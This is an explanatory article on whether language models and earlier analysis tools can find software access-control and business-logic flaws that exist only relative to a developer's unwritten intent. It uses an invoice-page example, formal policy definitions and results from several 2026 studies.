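# Can language models find software flaws that exist only relative to what the developer intended?

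## What is a flaw that exists only relative to intent?

A software vulnerability is a defect that lets someone make a program do what it should not do. Some vulnerabilities break rules that apply to every program, such as not writing outside reserved memory, so a tool can look for them without information about the program's purpose. Others depend on what one particular application is for. A customer's ability to open a certain document, for example, is a flaw only if the people responsible for the application did not want customers to open it, and often they never wrote that down. Engineers have mostly found such flaws by reading the code or by trying out the running application from several accounts. Large language models (LLMs) can also read code and documentation, and in 2026 several research groups measured whether these models can infer the unwritten rule, find where software breaks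 it and write a correct fix.

### An invoice page

Suppose a web application lets customers view their invoices. The browser requests an invoice by its number. The server confirms that the visitor has logged in, fetches the invoice from the database and sends it back. It checks nothing else, so a logged-in customer can get anyone's invoice by requesting its number.

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool that reads source code in search of such flaws, compares a page like this with a search page from the same imagined application. The search page is behind the same login check and has an SQL injection flaw. It pastes the visitor's text straight into a command in SQL, the language programs use to communicate with databases, so a visitor can change the command itself, not just the search terms. The programmer can fix this by passing the text to the database separately,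 as data. No developer wants visitors to rewrite database commands, so the same rule applies to every application: text from a request must not reach a command in a form that can alter it. A static analyser, which searches source code using rules written in advance, can trace the text from the request to the command and report the danger.

The invoice page has nothing like that to trace. Its query lacks a condition requiring the invoice to belong to the requester's account. Duarte and colleagues point out that the same code would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents.

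The standard defences against injection do not help either. *CWE-639*, an entry in the public dictionary of software weaknesses that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, gives almost the same example. Its sample code passes the invoice number to the database in the approved way, which prevents injection, but still displays any invoice to any user. The programmer plainly had some idea of the rule, because the interface shows each user a list of their own invoices. But the code does not stop a user from requesting an invoice number that is not on the list.

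### Authentication, authorization and business logic

The login check handles authentication, which establishes who the visitor is. The invoice page has no authorization, which decides what an identified visitor may do. Duarte and colleagues write authorization as a relation, permitted(u, r), which holds when user u may act on resource r. Each application defines this relation for itself. Broken access control means the code fails to enforce the relation, so it allows a request that the application's intended policy would deny. The check may be missing, or it may test the wrong user, resource, role or scope. In the second case, the code seems protected to anyone who only looks for the presence of a check.

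The invoice page is an example of an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), in which a user reaches another user's record by supplying its identifier. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, also uses the term "broken object-level authorization". MITRE suspects that IDOR is a part of this but wants more research into how people use the two names. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that the names combine. The first is how much the faulty check exposes: a whole function, such as an administrator's control panel; a single object, such as an invoice; or one property of an object that the user may otherwise see. The second is whether the user reaches a peer's resources or gains a superior's powers, and the third is whether the user can read data or change it. In this scheme, the invoice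 page lets users read single objects that belong to their peers.

Business-logic flaws are a wider class of flaws that violate one application's own rules about its users, resources or workflows. OWASP's *Business logic vulnerability* gives the examples of a shop that hands over a product before verifying the transaction and a firm where nobody reviews transactions above $2,000. Many firms deliberately ship goods before payment, so doing so is a flaw only where the firm has decided that payment must come first. OWASP's rule of thumb is that if you must truly understand the business to understand the vulnerability, you probably have a business-logic problem.

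OWASP uses the term narrowly. It separates business-logic flaws from missing or broken security controls, including access control, and complains that people apply the label to whatever a scanner cannot find. MITRE files IDOR under both business-logic errors and authorization errors, and its *CWE Grouping* on business logic records a debate over whether business-logic flaws are new or only variations on familiar ones. The 2026 research on language models mostly follows the wider usage, in which broken access control often counts as a business-logic flaw. The wider usage is better for a question about intent, because the shop's rule about payment and the billing application's rule about invoices each come from a decision somebody made about one application.

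*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this difference. It sorts vulnerabilities into three tiers by how specific the broken invariant is to one application. An invariant is a property that a program should always keep true. The lowest tier covers invariants of the language runtime, such as those governing memory and threads. The middle tier, which includes SQL injection, covers invariants about components that many applications use, such as databases, file systems and command shells. The top tier is business logic, where the invariant is a policy about the application's own users, resources and workflows. The invoice page belongs in this tier. The paper's benchmark, AnonVul, contains 132 real business-logic flaws, on which the best AI agent succeeded in 23% of attempts.

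The tiers differ in who can state the rule. Someone who knows only the programming language can say what counts as a memory error. The author of an analyser can state the injection rule once for a language and its libraries. The invoice rule has to come from someone who knows the billing application. The top tier also doesn't correspond to any one coding mistake. The 132 flaws in AnonVul carry 36 different labels from MITRE's dictionary.

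### Intended and implemented policy

Liu and colleagues supply a definition exact enough to count with. Let W be an application and Q the set of all requests it can receive. The intended policy, P, assigns to every request in Q either "allow" or "deny". The implemented policy, P_impl, does the same, but the code alone determines its answers, so a tester can observe them. The flaw is then a set of requests:

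Vuln(W) = { q ∈ Q : P(q) = deny and P_impl(q) = allow }

The application has a broken access control vulnerability exactly when this set is not empty. Over-restriction is the opposite error:

Over(W) = { q ∈ Q : P(q) = allow and P_impl(q) = deny }

Suppose the billing application has three accounts, Ana, Ben and Caro, and each owns one invoice. Each account can request any of the three invoices, which makes nine possible requests. The page checks only that the requester is logged in, and all three can log in, so P_impl allows all nine. How many of the nine are violations depends on which requests the developer intended to allow.

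If only owners may read their invoices, P allows three requests and the other six are violations. If the three are partners who share their invoices, P allows all nine, so Vuln(W) is empty and there is no flaw. If Caro is the accountant and may read everything, P allows Caro's three requests and lets Ana and Ben read their own invoices. The other four requests, in which Ana or Ben opens someone else's invoice, are violations.

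The obvious fix is to add a condition that the invoice must belong to the person requesting it. The new code then allows three requests and denies six, regardless of what anyone intended.

| Intended policy | Requests that P allows | Violations in the original code | Requests wrongly denied after the owner-only fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the owner may read | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| All three share their invoices | 9 | 0 | 6 |
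| Caro is the accountant and may read all | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The fix is correct under the owner-only policy, but it breaks a working application for the partners. The accountant's case is the most misleading, because the fix closes all four violations and a tester who tried only the forbidden requests would pass it. But the fix also blocks Caro's legitimate access to the other two invoices.

For this reason Liu and colleagues, in whose tests the best agent repaired real flaws in 79% of attempts, require two things of a repair. The patch must deny every request that exploits the reported flaw, and it must not deny any legitimate request that the old code allowed. In symbols, the second requirement is Over(W_π) ⊆ Over(W), where W_π is the application after the patch π. It covers only legitimate requests because a patch that still allowed everything the old code allowed would fix nothing. The first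 requirement covers only requests that exploit the reported flaw, which may be fewer than all of Vuln(W), so how much a patch must close depends on how widely one reads the report.

The definition fits the invoice case more neatly than it fits most real cases. Liu and colleagues assume that every application follows some intended policy, documented or not, and that this policy determines whether each request is allowed. That is a strong assumption. If nobody at the billing company ever considered whether a customer who has closed an account may still read last year's invoices, P probably has no value for that request. Workflow rules also fit less easily. Whether a shop may release a product depends on whether the customer has paid, so the state of the order has to count as part of the request. The definition still works for clear cases, but a model or a person trying to recover P may sometimes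 be looking for a decision that no one made.

### Why nothing crashes

Testing software requires an oracle, a way to recognise that the observed behaviour is wrong. AddressSanitizer is a general oracle for memory errors. It monitors a program as it runs and detects out-of-bounds reads and writes, as well as uses of memory that the program has already released. A tester can feed the program random input for days and wait for AddressSanitizer to report an error, without knowing what the program is for.

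Broken access control produces no crash or error. The invoice page runs the same steps and reports success whether it sends Ana her own invoice or Ben's. Yang and colleagues describe a real case, since fixed, in Graylog, an application for managing log files. Ordinary users were meant to create access tokens, digital keys that let the holder act as a given user, only for their own accounts. The faulty versions checked whether the caller had permission to create tokens but not whose account the new token was for, so an ordinary user could obtain a token with an administrator's powers. The forbidden call differed from a permitted one only in that the token was for someone else's account. Both returned the same successful response, so a test that checks only for crashes or error codes would miss the flaw.

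To score models on such flaws, researchers therefore have to build an oracle for each one. Liu and colleagues plant an unguessable marker in one user's record and check whether it appears in a response to another user. To detect forbidden changes, they inspect the database directly. Yang and colleagues install a hidden monitor in each application and confirm that it fires on the vulnerable version but not on the fixed one. These oracles are precise, but someone who already knew the answer, and had the published advisory and official patch, had to specify what each should look for. Each oracle is in effect a small, executable piece of P. A tool that examines an unfamiliar application for unknown flaws has no such oracle and must first work out what the application should forbid.

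Over-restriction is just as hard to notice, because a wrongful refusal looks like access control working correctly. Liu and colleagues observe that a substantial fraction of patches pass the test for the attack but block legitimate use, and that some deny everyone. A project's own tests seldom catch this because they rarely cover the pages and roles involved. The researchers therefore wrote another test for each flaw to confirm that people who should have access still get it.

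MITRE's entry on IDOR, however, rates the effectiveness of automated static analysis as "High". The accompanying text says only that such tools can find "some instances", and it describes tracing data from a source to a dangerous operation, a technique that suits injection. The rating is hard to reconcile with the results of Duarte and colleagues, who ran two widely used analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, on 30 published access-control flaws and found that neither detected any. They argue persuasively that an analyser can easily list every query that selects a record by a number taken from the request, but that such a query is a defect only if the policy restricts callers to their own records and nothing elsewhere in the application enforces that restriction. Without that information, a rule can only flag all of these queries or none.

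### Whose intent counts?

The definition has a single P, but an application usually has several people behind it, and they may want different things.

The programmer's intent is a poor basis for the policy. In MITRE's invoice example, the programmer had not considered every number a visitor might send. If the policy were whatever the programmer had in mind, it would not cover the unconsidered numbers, so there would be no flaw. According to Liu and colleagues, the policy P is set by the application's designers or comes from the compliance requirements of its line of business. On this view, a programmer who misunderstands the policy makes an ordinary mistake and does not change the policy.

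Designers and the law can also disagree. Suppose the invoices are medical bills and the designers want Caro to read them all, but the country's privacy law forbids it. The original page permits four violations under the designers' policy and six under the law. The owner-only fix wrongly denies two requests under the designers' policy but makes no errors under the law. The formula works equally well with either policy and doesn't help us choose between them.

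The law and the developer's intent often agree, and then the law mainly adds a penalty. Liu and colleagues cite the €251 million fine that the Irish Data Protection Commission imposed on Meta in December 2024 over an access-control defect that exposed the profiles of 29 million users. There is no reason to think Meta's designers wanted that exposure either.

The rule may also come from a promise to users. Duarte and colleagues recount that in November 2025, an access control flaw in OpenReview, a website many machine-learning conferences use for peer review, revealed who had written, reviewed and overseen the more than 10,000 papers submitted to one conference. People who obtained the names harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The organizers restored the scores to what they were before the breach and assigned every submission a new area chair, but they could not restore the anonymity.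 A page showing the same information would be normal at a journal that prints its reviewers' names.

Research on language models mostly settles the question of intent by convention. The studies by Liu, Duarte and Yang and their colleagues all use published flaws that the maintainers have fixed, and treat the fix as the record of what the maintainers wanted. This sensibly keeps the researchers from imposing their own ideas of good policy. But when maintainers reply that the behaviour is deliberate, there is no fix, so these disputed cases, in which intent is hardest to infer, tend to drop out of the data.

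### How common are these flaws?

OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) ranks broken access control first, as did the 2021 edition. Injection is fifth, insecure design sixth and authentication failures seventh. Contributors supplied data on more than 2.8 million applications, and on average 3.73% of those tested had one or more of the 40 weaknesses that OWASP groups under broken access control. Besides frequency, OWASP weighs how easily attackers can exploit a weakness and how much harm results. Cryptographic failures rank fourth, although they were slightly more frequent at 3.80%.

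The 3.73% figure is at best a rough guide to flaws that depend on intent. The category is broad and now includes server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. That flaw has more in common with injection than with the invoice page. But OWASP acknowledges that its data are largely limited to what the industry can test for automatically. Automatic tests are weakest where the rule is specific to one application, so the data probably understate the share of applications with such flaws.

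MITRE instead counts the weaknesses behind individual vulnerabilities in the public CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Its most recent ranking, the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), uses 39,080 records from June 2024 to June 2025. SQL injection is second, and missing authorization is fourth, up from ninth a year earlier. Incorrect authorization is 17th and improper access control is 19th. The weakness behind the invoice page, which MITRE calls "authorization bypass through user-controlled key", rose from 30th to 24th.

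The trend may partly reflect a change in method. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) explains that the organization stopped mapping its records to a simplified list of 130 weaknesses, and that four entries went unranked in earlier years only because of the old method. Improper access control appears to be one of the four, so its arrival in the Top 25 is weak evidence that it has become more common.

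The same ranking shows how many of the records under each weakness appear in a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Missing authorization and the invoice-page weakness have none, whereas injection into operating-system commands has 20. Attackers may well prefer flaws that give them control of a whole machine. Some exploitation of flaws like the invoice-page one has also very likely gone unnoticed, because a request for someone else's invoice looks like any other request in a server's logs.

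## Can intent be recovered from code at all?

Researchers who treat a maintainer's fix as the record of intent can study a flaw only after someone has fixed it. A tool that examines unfamiliar code must infer the intended policy, P, from the code and any accompanying documents. There is a short argument that the code alone can never determine P.

Anyone who fully understands an application's code knows P_impl and can predict every response. But if the intended policy is "allow whatever this code allows", Vuln(W) and Over(W) are both empty, so the application has no access-control flaw of either kind. The same is true of every program, no matter how much data it leaks. To report a flaw, a tool has to judge the code against a different policy, and P_impl provides no basis for choosing a different policy over this one.

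There are 2⁹ = 512 possible policies for the nine requests in the invoice example. The original page matches one of them exactly and violates each of the other 511 at least once. For each of those 511, the code can be explained by supposing that the developer meant to deny the requests that violate the policy and forgot to.

### The same problem with people's preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a similar result about people. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer what a person wants from what that person does. Such methods usually assume that people choose the best available action, apart from random errors. But people also err systematically, because they forget things, plan badly and hold false beliefs. The program must therefore infer both what the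 person wants and how the person turns wants into actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann represent the wants as a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1. A planner p takes a reward function and returns behaviour π, which fixes the person's action in every situation. (They call π a "policy", but it describes what a person does, not who may do what.) A pair (p, R) explains the person when

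p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is to choose a planner that returns the same behaviour whatever reward function it is given. So even an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose someone drinks tea every morning although coffee is available. They might value tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and pick the drink they value more. They might value tea at −1 and coffee at 0, and always pick the one they value less. Or they might value neither and drink tea out of habit.

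Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest account that fits is not enough to single out the first explanation, the sensible one. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. Applying p to R gives π, so any pair that explains π contains enough information to produce it and can't be much simpler than π itself. But a few short operations turn π into a silly explanation. One pairs a planner that always returns π with a reward of zero for everything. Another pairs a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does. These pairs are hardly more complex than π, so they are among the simplest explanations.

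Simplicity also cannot distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, then (−p, −R) fits it too, because the two reversals cancel. The second explanation is almost as simple as the first, since it adds only two minus signs.

The result depends on the language used for the descriptions. Somebody could invent a language in which the true explanation is written "0" and all others take pages, and Armstrong and Mindermann can only exclude such languages as unreasonable. They also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the true explanation is more complex than the silly ones, since it must specify details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

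Whatever a program does based on its guess about what someone wants, some reward function that fits all the observations would make its regret at least half the maximum possible. Regret is the value the program loses compared with the best course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such a program needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share such assumptions.

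### How far the argument carries over to code

The theorem concerns people and rewards, so applying it to software is an analogy. P_impl takes the place of behaviour and P the place of the reward function. The developer, with whatever skill or carelessness, takes the place of the planner. The invoice page then has at least these explanations:

| The developer | Intended policy | How the page came about | Violations |
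|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Allow all nine requests | Wrote exactly that | 0 |
| Forgetful | Only the owner may read | Left out a check | 6 |
| Perverse | Deny all nine requests | Reversed every answer | 9 |
| Indifferent | None | Wrote a page with no rule in mind | Undefined |

If we prefer the simplest explanation of code, we will conclude that the developer intended what it does. The rule "any logged-in user may read any invoice" is short and matches the code exactly, without assuming a mistake. If we applied this preference consistently, we would never find a flaw of this kind in any application.

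Choosing the simplest explanation can fail to reveal what the developer intended, even where the code follows a pattern. An online shop might have 45 administrator pages, of which 41 check that the visitor is an administrator and four do not. The developer may have meant to restrict all 45 pages and forgotten four checks, or may have meant to leave those four pages open. Both explanations have to list the same four pages, so they are about equally long. Most people would guess that the developer forgot the checks, because they believe that policies tend to be regular and mistakes irregular. That belief comes from experience with software and the people who write it.

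The analogy is weakest when it comes to the developer, because we know a good deal about developers. They usually try to make the application work, try it out in ordinary use, and sometimes forget things. Ruling out a perverse developer is also a normative assumption, but it is a modest and safe one, and it removes most of the 511 rival policies. It doesn't choose between those that remain plausible, such as the owner-only, shared and accountant policies, because each requires a competent person to have made at most one ordinary slip.

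Code also contains more than behaviour. Deleting every comment and replacing every name with a random string leaves P_impl unchanged but removes much of the evidence about what the developer meant. A theorem about behaviour does not directly cover that evidence. One could extend it by counting the writing of comments as behaviour, but then a developer whose comments all mislead would fit the evidence as well as an honest one. Again, ruling out the misleading developer requires an assumption, though one that few people would reject.

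Finally, one can ask the developer, though this gets P from people rather than from code. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people's reports about themselves settle what they want, since the answers change with trivial details such as the order of the questions. This worry matters less for software, because a company can decide what the rule is from now on.

Even when several explanations fit equally well, the choice between them can matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by one of the two authors, discusses two physical theories that always make the same predictions, so no data can separate them and either will do for prediction. But the developer who has to repair the invoice page must choose between the owner-only and shared policies, because they call for different code.

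Philosophers of computing have approached the problem through the idea of a specification. Raymond Turner, in *Specification* (2011), argues that a description becomes a specification when somebody gives it authority over the thing described. If a program then disagrees with it, the error is in the program rather than in the description. Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero, in *Miscomputation* (2013), sort computing errors by the level at which they arise, from the specification down to the machine that runs the code. On a scheme like this, any error in the invoice page lies between what the designers wanted and what the programmer wrote, because the machine executes each instruction perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann trace their own difficulty to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

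Working detection tools nevertheless exist. Each relies on an assumption about how the developer's intent leaves traces, and fails when that assumption is wrong.

### Most of the code is right

In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues proposed treating the different parts of a large program as evidence of what its programmers believed. If two parts imply contradictory beliefs, at least one belief is wrong, and this can be known without knowing what is correct.

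For example, a driver in the Linux operating system checked whether a pointer, a variable that holds a memory address, was null, meaning it pointed nowhere. If it was, the driver printed an error message that included a value stored at that address. The check implies that the programmer thought the pointer might be null, but reading the value implies that the programmer thought it was not. A tool can report this contradiction with no other information about the driver.

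Most rules do not show up as flat contradictions, so Engler and colleagues also count. They begin with a template such as "operation X needs security check Y", try it on every suitable pair in the code, and record how often the code complies. They then rank the exceptions by the score

z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of times the operation occurs, e is the number of times the code follows the supposed rule, and p₀ is the expected rate of compliance, typically 0.9. A rule that the code follows 999 times in 1,000 scores 10.4, so the single exception goes near the top of the list for a person to inspect. The shop's administrator check, present on 41 pages out of 45, would score only 0.25. The method needs many cases, and operating systems supply them. Engler and colleagues found hundreds of errors in Linux and OpenBSD, many of which led to immediate patches.

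The method misses errors that programmers make most of the time. Engler and colleagues made up an example program that uses a shared variable three times, but only once while holding a certain lock (a device that stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once). The method would usually reject the idea that the lock protects that variable. Engler and colleagues reply that programmers are usually right, and that otherwise "we have much bigger concerns than a few concurrency bugs". This is fair for locks in an operating system, but it is little help with a billing application that has a single page for opening invoices, because there are no similar pages to compare it with.

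Other researchers applied the idea to permissions. In *AutoISES*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2008) looked for missing security checks in Linux, where developers must call one function before each file read or write and another before mapping a file into memory. In *A Security Policy Oracle*, Srivastava, Bond and colleagues compared separate implementations of the same Java library. They assumed that independent teams meant to enforce the same permissions, so a check present in one version and absent from another suggests a mistake. The comparison would miss a check that every team forgot. It also requires a second, independent implementation of the same design, which few companies have for software such as their billing application.

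### Ordinary users do what the developer expected

Ordinary users mostly follow the links an application shows them and fill in its forms as expected. Felmetsger, Cavedon and colleagues, in *Toward Automated Detection of Logic Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (2010), took such use as evidence of what the developer intended. Their tool, Waler, records an application while scripts imitate typical sessions, such as opening an account, buying something or changing a setting as an administrator. An existing tool, Daikon, infers likely invariants from the recordings. It starts with simple hypotheses about the program's variables, for instance that one always equals a constant or always exceeds another, and discards any that a run contradicts. Waler then searches for other routes through the application on which a surviving invariant fails.

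The shop with 45 administrator pages is a real one that Felmetsger and colleagues examined. For one of the four unprotected pages, Daikon produced three invariants: the visitor was logged in, the visitor had administrator rights, and the visitor's user name was one particular e-mail address. The third held only because the recordings were limited. But all three held in every recorded run, so it was impossible to tell from the recordings alone which were rules and which were coincidences.

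Waler also assumes that an invariant is intended if the code enforces it with a check on at least one route, and coincidental if no route does. The usual route to the page went through a menu that checked for administrator rights, but no route checked for the e-mail address. Waler therefore discarded the address invariant and reported that a customer with an ordinary account could use the page.

This rule fails if the developer never wrote the check anywhere. For such cases Waler makes one exception. If a value in the database always equals a value in the user's session, Waler treats the equality as intended even without a supporting check. This exception caught message boards that let one user edit another's posts, because the author and the editor were always the same person in the recordings. It could plausibly catch the flaw in the invoice page too, if everyone in the recordings opened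 only their own invoices. If the recordings included Caro the accountant, the equality would fail in some runs and Daikon would discard it.

On another message board, Waler found no violation of any of 81,832 likely invariants. The board asked users for a password when they logged in and then ignored it. This is a failure of authentication, not authorization, but it shows the limit of the method. No part of the code used the password, so the code was consistent with the rules that Daikon inferred. The board also published a list of its users with their private information. Felmetsger and colleagues call both problems serious. The login page is clearly a flaw, but whether the list is one depends on the researchers' own idea of what a message board should keep private, since some sites exist to publish a directory of their members.

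Waler found about 30 flaws in four public applications and 18 in eight student projects. The student projects are a useful test because the students had received written rules, including security rules. Six of the eight projects broke these rules or contained related flaws. *Toward Black-Box Detection of Logic Flaws in Web Applications* (2014) describes a similar approach that needs only recordings of network traffic, and reports ten new logic flaws in seven online shops.

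Felmetsger and colleagues note that automatic crawlers cannot make the recordings, because crawlers do not use an application the way its developer meant. Someone who understands the application has to choose the normal sessions, and in doing so adds their own understanding of its purpose to the analysis.

### Similar pages need the same check

*RoleCast* (Son, McKinley and Shmatikov, 2011) assumes that pages meant for the same kind of user should perform the same checks, instead of relying on recorded sessions. Checks are coded differently in different applications, so the tool first has to work out what a check looks like.

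RoleCast finds each operation that changes the database and the decisions in the code that control whether the operation runs. It keeps only the decisions where one outcome ends the program quickly and the other leads to much more code, because a failed permission check usually ends in an early exit. It then groups the routes to these operations by role. Developers tend to keep administrator pages and customer pages in separate files, so RoleCast picks the grouping whose groups share the fewest files. Within each role, it treats a variable as relevant to security if at least half of the routes check it, and it reports the routes that don't.

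On 11 applications, this procedure found 13 flaws and raised three false alarms. One flaw was a page on a domain-name trading site that deleted records without checking that the visitor was a member. When the researchers left out the roles and expected the same checks everywhere, the false alarms rose to 34.

RoleCast would miss the invoice page because it deliberately ignores operations that only read from the database. Only some reads need protection. A login page, for example, must fetch a stored password before it can identify the visitor. Son and colleagues saw no way to tell which reads need protection without a specification from the programmer. RoleCast also misses checks that are present but wrong, because it records which variables the code checks but not how it checks them.

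One of RoleCast's false alarms came from a news site that added one to a counter whenever somebody opened an article. Other changes to the site's database required a login, and this one did not. RoleCast reported it, although a news site's readers are mostly anonymous and the site presumably meant to count them. Elsewhere, Son and colleagues found four relatively harmless unprotected updates, such as counters, and classified them as real violations of the intended behaviour. They may have been right each time, but they had to judge the reports by hand.

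### The database records who owns what

Many databases contain a more direct trace of intent in their foreign keys, which are columns whose values identify rows in another table. A table of books, for example, may have a column for the user who owns each book. *BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) uses such columns to reconstruct ownership. It sits between users and an unmodified application, identifies who is making a request, looks up who owns the requested record, and blocks the request if the two do not match. BACGUARD does not detect flaws, but a detector could use the same assumption that a record with an owner is private unless something indicates otherwise.

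In one deliberately flawed test application, any logged-in user could read any book by giving its title. BACGUARD blocked these requests when the table of books listed someone else as the owner. Across six applications, its two best versions blocked every test attack and at most 0.7% of legitimate requests. These rates come from repeating a small set of requests many times (five attacks and 27 legitimate requests on the main test application), so they are weak evidence of how BACGUARD would perform on larger applications with unusual rules.

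Some records are meant to be opened by people who don't own them. Grafana, a program for displaying measurements, lets users share a snapshot of their data with anyone who has its secret key. To block a flaw in this feature, which Grafana's developers have since fixed, Ndebugre had to treat snapshots as a separate kind of object that anyone with a valid key can open, because a rule that admitted only the owner would have stopped users from sharing them.

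In the invoice example, too, the column that links an invoice to an account identifies the owner but not who else may read the invoice. It is identical under the owner-only, shared and accountant policies. BACGUARD takes evidence of who else has access from the application's interface documentation or from observed traffic.

Applications also grant access in ways that don't depend on an owner column. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists five kinds of access check. The code may compare the caller with the owner, fetch only the caller's records, consult a permission function, follow a link from a record to a parent record that the caller may use, or admit only certain roles. The paper's detection tool does not cover deliberate share links.

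### The developer states the rule

A tool can avoid much of this guessing if the developer supplies the policy. In *Finding Security Bugs in Web Applications*, Near and Jackson tried to minimize the developer's work by compiling a catalogue of common access-control patterns. The developer only has to match the application's types of data with the types in the catalogue. Their tool, Space, then checks that every exposure of data in the code fits one of the patterns.

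A tool of this kind would report the original page if the developer of the billing application matched invoices with a type of record that only its owner may read. It would report nothing if the developer chose a shared type by mistake. If the company had an arrangement missing from the catalogue, such as an outside accountant with access for one month a year, the tool would report a page that works as intended.

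The bigger obstacle is that developers rarely write such rules down. Felmetsger and colleagues found in 2010 that requirement and design documents were almost never available, and Son and colleagues observed in 2011 that few developers provided explicit policies for their web applications.

### When maintainers and reporters disagree

Asking the developer doesn't always settle whether a behaviour is a flaw. The public CVE list marks a record as "disputed" when someone contests that the reported behaviour is a vulnerability. One such record, CVE-2023-24055, concerns KeePass, which stores passwords in an encrypted database. According to the record, someone who could change KeePass's configuration file could obtain the passwords in plain text. The vendor's position, also given in the record, is that the database is not intended to be secure against someone with that much access to the computer.

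The vendor and the reporter agreed about what KeePass did but disagreed about P, so understanding the code better could not have settled the matter. The vendor's position is reasonable because someone who controls a computer can usually steal passwords from it in other ways. The reporter's position is also reasonable, because people use a password manager to keep their passwords from being read.

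KeePass's developer then changed the program anyway, so that from version 2.53.1 it always asks for the master key before exporting passwords. A benchmark that treats every fix as an admission of a flaw would label the old behaviour a vulnerability, although the developer had explicitly denied that it was one. Maintainers may change a program because users are worried, or because the change takes little work. A fix is therefore better evidence of what they want from then on than of what they intended before.

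### What a language model could add

Earlier tools used names and comments less than any other trace of intent. Engler and colleagues did give priority to pairs of functions with words such as "lock" and "unlock" in their names. They called such features "latent specifications" because programmers include them to communicate their intent to other programmers. But the researchers had to list the useful words in advance. A language model can read any name or comment, including one that occurs in only one application.

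A model can also draw on knowledge of how similar businesses work. For the invoice page, it could consider that most companies don't show one customer's bills to another, that the interface lists only the user's own invoices, and that the table has a column for the account. It wouldn't need a second invoice page for comparison. Similar knowledge might have helped with the cases the older tools failed on, such as knowing that a password field exists so that the program can check the password, or that a news site counts readers who have not logged in.

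Even applications built with the same tools divide up access in different ways. Duarte and colleagues therefore have a model identify, before it judges any page, whether the application separates users by who owns each record, by ranked roles or by both. They found that the model has to infer this from the application's own code because the web framework does not determine it.

A model's background knowledge is a set of normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Its training text includes many passages in which people explain what they meant a program to do, or complain that it does something else, so the model can learn about intent from more than behaviour. But it learns what people usually intend, and the three partners who share their invoices have an unusual arrangement. A model that knows only that invoices are normally private will report their working application as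 flawed.

Relying on names also has a drawback. Yang, Kang and colleagues cite earlier findings that renaming things in code can flip a model's verdict on it. This is plainly an error when the question is what the code does, since renaming doesn't change behaviour, but it sometimes makes sense when the question is what the developer intended. If a developer renames a table from "invoices" to "shared documents", P_impl stays the same, but a careful human reader would become less sure that only the owner should have access.

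## Can models find missing or wrong permission checks by reading source code?

Knowing that invoices are normally private helps a model only if it opens the code that displays them and notices any checks that protect that code. In 2025, coding agents (language models that can search and open files and decide what to read next) often failed at both. *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025), from the company that makes the Semgrep analyser, describes a test in which three agents, given a simple prompt, looked for IDORs in open-source applications. Of their 108 reports, 15 described real flaws that nobody had reported before. The most accurate agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, was right in 13 of its 59 reports (22%). It did best where the relevant code fitted into one function or file. Its 37 reports on code that spread its checks over several files or left them to the web framework were all wrong.

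Two academic studies from autumn 2026 surround the model with a scaffold, a program that decides what the model reads and what happens to its answers. ABSENTIA, by Duarte and colleagues, makes the model read every part of an application that answers requests, instead of letting it choose where to look. FLINT, by Yang, Kang and colleagues, lets the model clear a piece of code only if a conventional program can confirm the model's reasons. The studies therefore offer evidence on whether models miss these flaws because they look in the wrong places or because they misjudge what they read.

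### Reading an application one route at a time

A route is one kind of request that an application answers, such as "show the invoice with this number". ABSENTIA begins by listing the routes. One agent works out which framework, database and login library the application uses and how it divides up access. Two more agents read the routing files and write search patterns for how the application declares routes, queries its database and checks permissions. An ordinary program runs the patterns over the code and links each route to the code behind it. ABSENTIA combines the lists from both agents because later steps examine only the routes on the list.

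A separate agent then examines each route. The agent states in plain language what the route should guarantee and looks for the code that enforces it. It then tries to describe a request that the code would accept but the guarantee forbids, which Duarte and colleagues call "invariant falsification". On the invoice page, the guarantee might be that only the account that owns an invoice may read it, and the agent would falsify it by finding a request for another account's invoice that the code accepts. If the agent finds the guarantee enforced, it reports nothing. The agent is in effect guessing one small piece of the intended policy, P, and comparing it with what the code does.

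Duarte and colleagues tested ABSENTIA on BAC-BENCH (detection), their own set of 30 published access-control flaws from 25 open-source applications. (A benchmark of repairs has the same name.) Half of the flaws are IDORs, and ten are operations with no authorization check. The applications are large, with a median of 220 routes and 151,000 lines of code. ABSENTIA ran on MiniMax-2.5, which anyone can download, so a company could use it without sending private code to an outside service. Maintainers published all 30 flaws after June 2025, the latest date that MiniMax gives for training data in this family of models, so the model had probably not read about them.

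Each flaw comes with the vulnerable and fixed versions of the code. A tool separates the pair if it flags only the vulnerable version.

| Tool | Flaws found (of 30) | Pairs separated (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0 | 0 |
| Semgrep | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax-2.5 exploring freely | 3 | 3 |
| ABSENTIA with MiniMax-2.5 | 19 | 17 |

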